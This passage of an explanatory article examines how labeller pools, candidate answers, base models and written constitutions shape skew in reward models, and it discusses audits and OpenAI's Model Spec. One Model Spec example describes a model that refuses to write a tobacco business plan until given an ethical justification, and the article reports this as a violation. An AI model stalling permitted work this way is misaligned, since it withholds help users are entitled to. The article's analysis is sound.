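Requiring unanimous ratings gave a weak result because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left only about 260 of the 1,761 to train on.

The rating scale also mattered. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. The five-point reduction was therefore about 22% larger than the two-point one. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point scale, and the two-point version discarded neutral ratings. People who saw only two options might have answered differently.

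All these comparisons measure reductions in toxicity, not skew. A model can become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard and still serve one group better than another. The experiments support keeping individual ratings, but they do not show that doing so helped any particular group.

### Answers that labellers never see

Ali and colleagues got varied answers by telling a model to write from different points of view. Most preference datasets instead contain several ordinary answers to the same prompt, from one or more models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta paper that describes the Community Alignment dataset, uses the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, labellers can't express a preference for a religious one, and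 the reward model learns nothing about it.

To find out how often this happens, Meta's researchers first measured what people wanted. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adult population on age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for help with public speaking or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each.

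Each request had four candidate answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three represented the two ends of a dimension of values and a balanced position between them. The dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

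The researchers scored each traditional or survival choice 0, each balanced choice 0.5 and each secular-rational or self-expression choice 1, then averaged each person's scores. These averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across countries. For requests like these, a pool drawn from one country could therefore contain much of the variation found across all five countries. The World Values Survey shows larger differences between countries, but its questions cover subjects such as God and abortion.

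The 21 language models varied much less. Each wrote free-form answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o placed the answers on the two dimensions. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, so the language of the candidate answers can affect the range of values they express.

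The 41% figure leaves out every time a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other three answers, which gave participants two options of that kind. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing values, but it makes people look less satisfied with ordinary model answers than their choices suggest. Many may have preferred the default for reasons unrelated to either dimension.

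### How contrasting candidates change what a model can learn

Meta's researchers drew sets of four ordinary answers from a model. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

They had more success by asking a single model to write all four answers at once so that they "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. With 1,000 prompts, a labeller with traditional preferences could choose a traditional answer about 600 times instead of 150. To get the same number from ordinary answers, a developer would need about 4,000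 prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the candidate answers affected what a tuned model learned. They used PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: four ordinary ones from Llama, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and four contrasting ones from Llama. GPT-4o stood in for a labeller who consistently wanted a given value, choosing the answer that best expressed it. This favoured the older data, because a real pool would also contain people who wanted the opposite.

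The table shows how often a small Llama model, after DPO on each set, expressed the target value more strongly than the original model. A figure of 50% means tuning made no difference.

| Target value | Ordinary answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Contrasting answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
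| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Training on PRISM's answers moved the model some way towards traditional and survival values, but contrasting answers from one model worked far better than PRISM's ordinary answers from 21 models. Other training methods and a larger Llama model gave broadly the same result. However, showing the small model ten examples instead of training it failed to steer it towards survival values, even with contrasting answers.

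GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. It agreed with the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Its errors matter less here than they would in a test of quality, because it judged all three sets of answers. But the experiment tuned chat models rather than measuring a reward model's scores, and its labellers were simulated.

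The same limit applies to rubrics. A criterion such as "the answer respects the user's faith" may not distinguish between two secular answers, so recruiting more religious labellers, or letting them write the rubric, does little to capture this preference unless the candidate answers differ in how well they respect the user's faith.

The range of contrasting candidates depends on the model that writes them, which may leave out views that are rare in its training text. In a smaller study before the survey, Meta's researchers avoided this problem by letting participants write the answer they would have wanted, but this takes more work. Adding many traditional answers may also change how a reward model ranks other kinds of answers, as in Shirali and colleagues' example.

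### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used contrasting answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, while PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons. About two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labelling company hired the labellers and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

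For the opening message of each conversation, labellers chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer from Llama. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divided. For 44% of the comparisons, labellers also explained their choice in their own words. One labeller preferred an answer for "its measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

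Researchers could use these explanations to write a rubric, or to check whether the criteria they recover from choices match the reasons people gave.

Community Alignment removes several obstacles to a direct test by including varied labellers, varied answers, individual labels and many judgements of the same prompts. But the tuning experiments that justified its design used GPT-4o's choices on PRISM prompts, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment is less skewed. They do show that contrasting answers make preferences easier to learn.

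### The same labels on different base models

Even with varied labellers and answers, a reward model starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of what the language model learned from that text survives training on preferences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

They began with ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had each one score a long list of replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work that scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had favoured "Freedom".

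To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The order reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized.

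The same pattern appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. For each word, the researchers compared the probability $p$ that Gemma would give it as a reply with the probability $q$ that Llama would:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

A positive value means that the word is more likely from Llama than from Gemma. Averaging the two probabilities keeps words that are unlikely from both models from dominating the list. If "Freedom" has a probability of 20% from Gemma and 60% from Llama, the value is 0.44. A word with a probability of 0.01% from Llama, 100 times its probability from Gemma, gets about 0.0002.

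In a comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" ranked first of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

These comparisons cannot rule out every other difference between the ten finished reward models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and method for both. In a run on 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With other data, they compared runs on about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap.

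More data did not always solve the problem. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and training on about 100,000 pairs did not close the gap with either of the others. Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a gap remained between them too. The team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

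### What inherited values mean for a varied pool

If reward models trained on identical labels disagree about a question, the labels have not settled it. Most preference pairs concern things like coding, facts or style, and may contain little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love. Where the pairs contain no evidence, the reward model's preferences come from the base model's tendencies. The number of relevant pairs probably matters more than the total, so 100,000 is not a general target. PRISM is well below that figure and Community Alignment is above it, but the experiment used neither dataset.

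Christian and colleagues found a difference between reward models, but they did not compare the models' rankings with human ones, so the result does not show how closely either model matches a stated population. Llama's preference for agency might match some people better than Gemma's preference for communion. One-word replies are also very different from normal chatbot answers. Earlier tests with longer replies found similar patterns, but the controlled training runs used models of only two or three billion parameters.

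A chat model can also keep values from its base model, because training penalises it for drifting from its starting point. Changing the labeller pool does not remove that influence.

Lai and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that adding labellers from a group is enough to bring a model closer to that group. In their study of content moderation, the models matched the largest demographic group in one labeller pool (169 people) less well than any other group. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same pattern, so Lai and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining. This remains a hypothesis because they did not compare the same model with and without that group's labels. It would also differ from the inheritance that Christian and colleagues found, because model families share this tendency.

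### Changing who writes the rules

In an early experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, kept the base model the same and changed the written rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models with one that members of the American public helped write.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements participants submitted, after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on a constitution could not fulfil.

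The voting patterns divided participants into two opinion groups. To choose statements that both groups supported, the researchers multiplied together the probabilities that a member of each group would agree:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement supported by 90% of each group scores 0.81. A statement supported by 99% of the first group and 60% of the second scores only 0.59, even if the first group is much larger. The final cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in the two groups needed just over 85% in each to pass.

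This rule prevents a large group from imposing a statement that a smaller one rejects, which averaging across everybody could allow, but it also means a small group can't add a statement it cares about if others oppose it. The resulting constitution contains what the two groups agreed on, so it cannot show how a model should handle the questions that divided them.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the base model, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds.

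The model with the public constitution gave less stereotyped answers on BBQ, a test that includes questions about people from different social groups where the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Its bias scores were lower for all nine characteristics tested, including age, race and religion. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

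Both models reflected the opinions of liberal Americans better than those of conservative ones, and using the public constitution did not measurably change that gap. The model trained on the public constitution matched every political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which people answering a survey rarely do.

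That explanation may also apply to part of the BBQ result. When the text does not say which of two people did something, a model that avoids taking sides will usually give the right answer. A rule favouring impartiality could therefore reduce stereotyping while making the model match people's political opinions less closely. A developer who measured only one of these effects would misjudge the rule's overall effect.

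People who compared the models in conversation noticed little difference in helpfulness. They judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

Because only the constitution changed, the experiment is good evidence that written rules can alter bias in a finished chat model. It is weaker evidence that public participation mattered, since Anthropic's staff could have written rules about impartiality and accessibility themselves, and a different sample of the public might have produced other rules. Separating the effect of the rules from the effect of who wrote them would require collecting constitutions from several different groups and training a separate model on each.

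## Audits of finished reward models and records of company practice

Anyone who can run a finished reward model can test it for skew, even without knowing who labelled its training data. Auditors need inputs whose scores would reveal a preference, and have used survey questions paired with each possible reply, pairs of texts with the same meaning in two dialects, and answers that people from known groups have already ranked.

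Some differences in a reward model's scores have no effect on the chat model trained with it. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Skywork, an open reward model, gave the same answer a higher score when the race mentioned was white or the gender was male. A uniform shift of this kind has no effect under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rescales the scores for each prompt separately. If two answers score 2 and 1 under one prompt and 1.5 and 0.5 under the other, the chat model learns the same thing from both prompts.

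However, Skywork's shift was larger for answers that the chat model wrote in response to the white and male prompts, so training could teach the chat model to answer the two kinds of prompt differently. Demir and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

### Survey answers

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle turned scores into percentages, for comparison with people's replies, using this formula:

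$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score for reply $c$ to question $q$, and the sum covers all possible replies. The seven models Elle tested in 2024 all date from 2023, so the results describe an older generation.

The reward models' closeness to PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B, and it depended more on the model than on the demographic group. A high figure does not necessarily mean that a model has learned what people think. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. On the version of the measure that Elle used for American surveys, a reward model that scores both replies equally gets 0.90. A model that scores "yes" 3 points higher than "no" gives "yes" a 95% probability and gets only 0.65, even though it ranks the majority's answer first.

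Elle also examined which groups each model matched best, using 493 questions from Pew surveys and 60 groups of Americans. The average correlation between the models' rankings of these groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean two models had the same ranking. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.30). The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models came closest to college-educated people, but their study used other models and tasks.

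The agreement between models suggests a shared skew, but some of the agreement could come from how divided each group is. Suppose one group splits 55–45 between two replies and another splits 90–10. A model that puts 60% on the first reply scores 0.95 for the first group and 0.70 for the second. A model that puts 40% on it scores 0.85 and 0.50. The two models prefer opposite replies, yet both match the more divided group better. This may help explain why Elle's models matched people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

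Elle then tried to correct the skew with three kinds of prompt. The first added a short self-description from a member of the target group, the second told the model to answer as a member, and the third added a question and answer about the relevant trait. Most models matched the target group better without any of them. Jin and colleagues had more success with written criteria, but they had trained their reward model to use them.

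The models' treatment of stereotypes was less consistent. On BBQ, Beaver never preferred the reply that the answer was unknown, while a smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it. But the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, including women and Hispanic people.

### Paired dialect texts

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on African American Language. The researchers started with RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs mostly in mainstream American English, and removed the items containing code. They then used two rule-based programs to change the grammar and spelling of the prompts and answers. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They assumed that the better answer in each pair stayed the same, which let them measure accuracy on both versions.

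All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal when the question was in mainstream English but preferred the answer "1234" when the question was in African American Language.

The researchers also compared the scores of matching texts in African American Language and mainstream English. All 17 models gave higher average scores to the mainstream version of the RewardBench answers. But on pairs written by people, nine models favoured African American Language, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear difference.

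Both sets of texts have weaknesses. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts. The translated texts contain spellings such as "uploat" and "date of buth", so a model may have penalised apparent typing errors rather than the dialect. A better test would use prompts and answers written by speakers of African American Language.

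More recent evidence also suggests that reward models do not penalise dialect uniformly. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models scored isolated words or word fragments unique to African American Language higher than those unique to standard American English. In full reasoning texts, the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the model. An auditor who tested only single words could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested whole answers.

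*Rejected Dialects* also tested which dialect the models favoured in a reply. All 17 favoured mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English.

### Accuracy for different groups

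A third kind of audit uses people's actual choices. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM. They turned participants' ratings into preference pairs and calculated the share of each group's pairs, $\alpha(s)$, on which the model agreed with the participant. The gap for a characteristic such as age is the largest difference between any two groups:

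$$\Delta = \max_{s,t}\,|\alpha(s)-\alpha(t)|$$

The table shows the range of gaps across the nine models, in percentage points, for six of the nine characteristics.

| Characteristic | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Models with significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 |
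| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 |

The gaps for religion are large partly because of the measure, since the largest difference between groups tends to grow with the number of groups. If a model were 65% accurate for every group and each group supplied 250 independent pairs, chance alone would produce an average gap of about five points among three groups and nine points among ten. Li and colleagues list ten religious groups and three genders. One of their models had a 10.1-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant.

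The differences between ethnic groups are stronger evidence of skew, since they were significant for every model. But PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so a model may do worse for a group because that group asked harder questions or saw answers that were close to each other in quality, rather than because the model favours another group's tastes.

Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of different groups, and then scored the answers. Non-religious perspectives received higher rewards than those of any religious group, and non-binary perspectives received lower rewards than male or female ones. The answers reflect language models' impressions of each group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that such impressions can exaggerate real differences, and a reward model might reasonably give caricatured answers lower scores.

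### A repair and its cost

To reduce the gaps, Li and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs of these simulated answers that had received different scores. Their method, FaRM, minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the scores of the two groups' answers closer together. The second keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

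| Measure | Gemma model, before | Gemma model, after | Llama model, before | Llama model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary chat (score) | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat (score) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety (score) | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning (score) | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

FaRM cut the average gap by more than 40% in both models. Li and colleagues estimate that it also reduced reward-modelling ability by about 8%. For the Llama model, this meant getting 13.9% of reasoning comparisons wrong instead of 5.5%.

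The accuracy gap between groups can shrink without any group being better served. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for one group and 60% for another, and retraining makes it choose at random on half of all pairs. Its accuracy falls to 60% and 55%, so the gap halves even though the model is less accurate for both groups. Li and colleagues report that FaRM improved agreement for groups the models had matched poorly, sometimes slightly reducing it for others. A developer using FaRM should publish each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

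FaRM's repair is easier to justify for differences of opinion than for disputes about fact. If two groups' answers differ in accuracy as well as outlook, giving them equal scores would reward a mistake.

### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

An audit measures what a reward model prefers, but the same preference can have several causes. The labellers may have shared it, the candidate answers may have offered little choice, or the base model may have had it before any labelling. To attribute the preference to the labeller pool, an auditor would need to know who labelled which pairs and under what instructions.

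Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment explains the gaps, since data-labelling work is concentrated in places where people speak good English and wages are low. They also suggest that the models reward Asian perspectives fairly well because many labellers are Asian, and reward North American perspectives fairly well because people there use chatbots more. These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because ordinary preference datasets do not record labellers' backgrounds.

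Two of their models started from Mistral-7B but were trained on different preference data. The models' largest gaps between religious groups were 14.9 and 9.9 points, so the base model alone probably does not determine the gaps. But the two datasets may have differed in prompts, answers and instructions as well as in labellers.

*Rejected Dialects* used a program to estimate how strongly texts resemble African American Language. Human-written examples of the dialect averaged 0.39, while the training data of the 13 models with public datasets scored between 0.05 and 0.08. A shortage of texts in the dialect could reduce accuracy even if every labeller judged such texts fairly. Recruiting more speakers of the dialect would then help only if they also wrote prompts or judged answers that used it.

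A reward model's trouble with the dialect may also start in its base model, before any training on preference data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle compared the changes that different texts would make to a language model during pretraining. Two versions of the same text in different dialects produced less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English.

With full records, an auditor could remove or reweight one group's labels, retrain the reward model and repeat the audit. If the skew changed, the labeller pool would be at least part of the cause.

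### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI publishes more about how it wants its models to behave than about how people label the models' answers. Its Model Spec, first released in 2024, sets out which instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a developer or user can change. It also gives examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide one, and demanding an ethical justification first is a violation.

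Someone who strongly disapproves of smoking might prefer the second answer. A labeller applying the Spec would have to reject it, so the Spec could serve as a prescriptive rubric. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec explains the intended behaviour but doesn't cover all of the company's training methods or internal policies. Readers can check whether an answer follows a published rule, but they cannot tell what instructions a labeller received or how the resulting label affected training.

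OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of the roughly 1,000 people who supplied the data for CoVal. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on subjects such as honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

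The 80% agreement is only indirect evidence of support for the Spec, because participants never voted on its rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, so the model might have matched many of the participants' rankings without the Spec. Having GPT-5 rank the answers again without it would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

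OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked the proposals against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

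The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It distinguished clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to understand, from changes to the principles themselves. It was less likely to adopt proposals that affected the highest-ranking rules. Staff considered risks that participants had not had to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule might enable mass manipulation or, in the case of erotica, affect children's safety.

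These are reasonable concerns, but they show that the participants had no authority in Coyne's sense. The participants supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI kept the power to decide. It did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI says it used the survey to change its written rules, and does not mention using the rankings to train a reward model. The survey could still affect training indirectly, because OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour in the Spec. OpenAI also published the survey data, so other developers could train on it. None of this shows that a more varied group now labels OpenAI's ordinary preference data.

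### What other records are public

Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, and DeepMind published the rules for Sparrow, its 2022 research chatbot. These documents let outsiders criticise the standards, but they do not record the judgements people made while applying them.

Information about labellers comes mainly from research projects. OpenAI reported the backgrounds of 19 InstructGPT contractors, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset links choices to individual labellers. Comparable details about the labellers for the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to be public.

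Some of what is known about current labelling comes from leaks. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers, checking among other things that ChatGPT does not flatter users too much. Other projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. OpenAI therefore has written standards for this work, but outsiders cannot check the labels against them because they have not seen the instructions.

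### Labellers who let a chatbot judge

A record of labellers' backgrounds is useful only if the labellers made the judgements themselves. Cox found that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor admitted using AI, and another said many people in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor, which said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. The interviews do not show what share of labels came from AI.

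Even a modest share could make a varied pool less varied in practice. Take the earlier example of groups A and B, who choose answer 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If each group supplies half the labels, the pool splits evenly. Now suppose that 30% of labellers in both groups give the task to the same chatbot, which always chooses answer 1. The share of labels for answer 1 becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$$

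The reward model learns a gap of 0.62 instead of zero, as if group A had supplied 69% of the labels. The demographic records would still show two equal groups.

Meta's researchers found that 21 language models expressed a much narrower range of values than people did. Labellers in Brazil and India who relied on such models might therefore submit similar choices, even if they used different chatbots and would have disagreed on their own.

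Common quality checks could miss labellers' use of chatbots, or even favour it. Two labellers who use the same chatbot will tend to agree, and a chatbot may give the same answer when an item is repeated. Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, can catch people who choose at random but is less likely to catch those who use AI consistently. A detailed rubric may not help either, since a chatbot can fill in a verdict and a reason for every criterion.

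According to Cox, reviewers of contractors' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They are also barred from using Grammarly and AI translation. The ban on these tools may protect the independence of their judgements, but it could make the work harder for people who are less confident in English, and so narrow the pool in another way.

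Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices weaken whatever preference the other labellers share, while labels from a common chatbot can create a preference that the labellers never had. If 80% of careful labellers prefer one of two answers but a fifth of the pool chooses at random, the share choosing that answer falls to 74% and the learned reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05.
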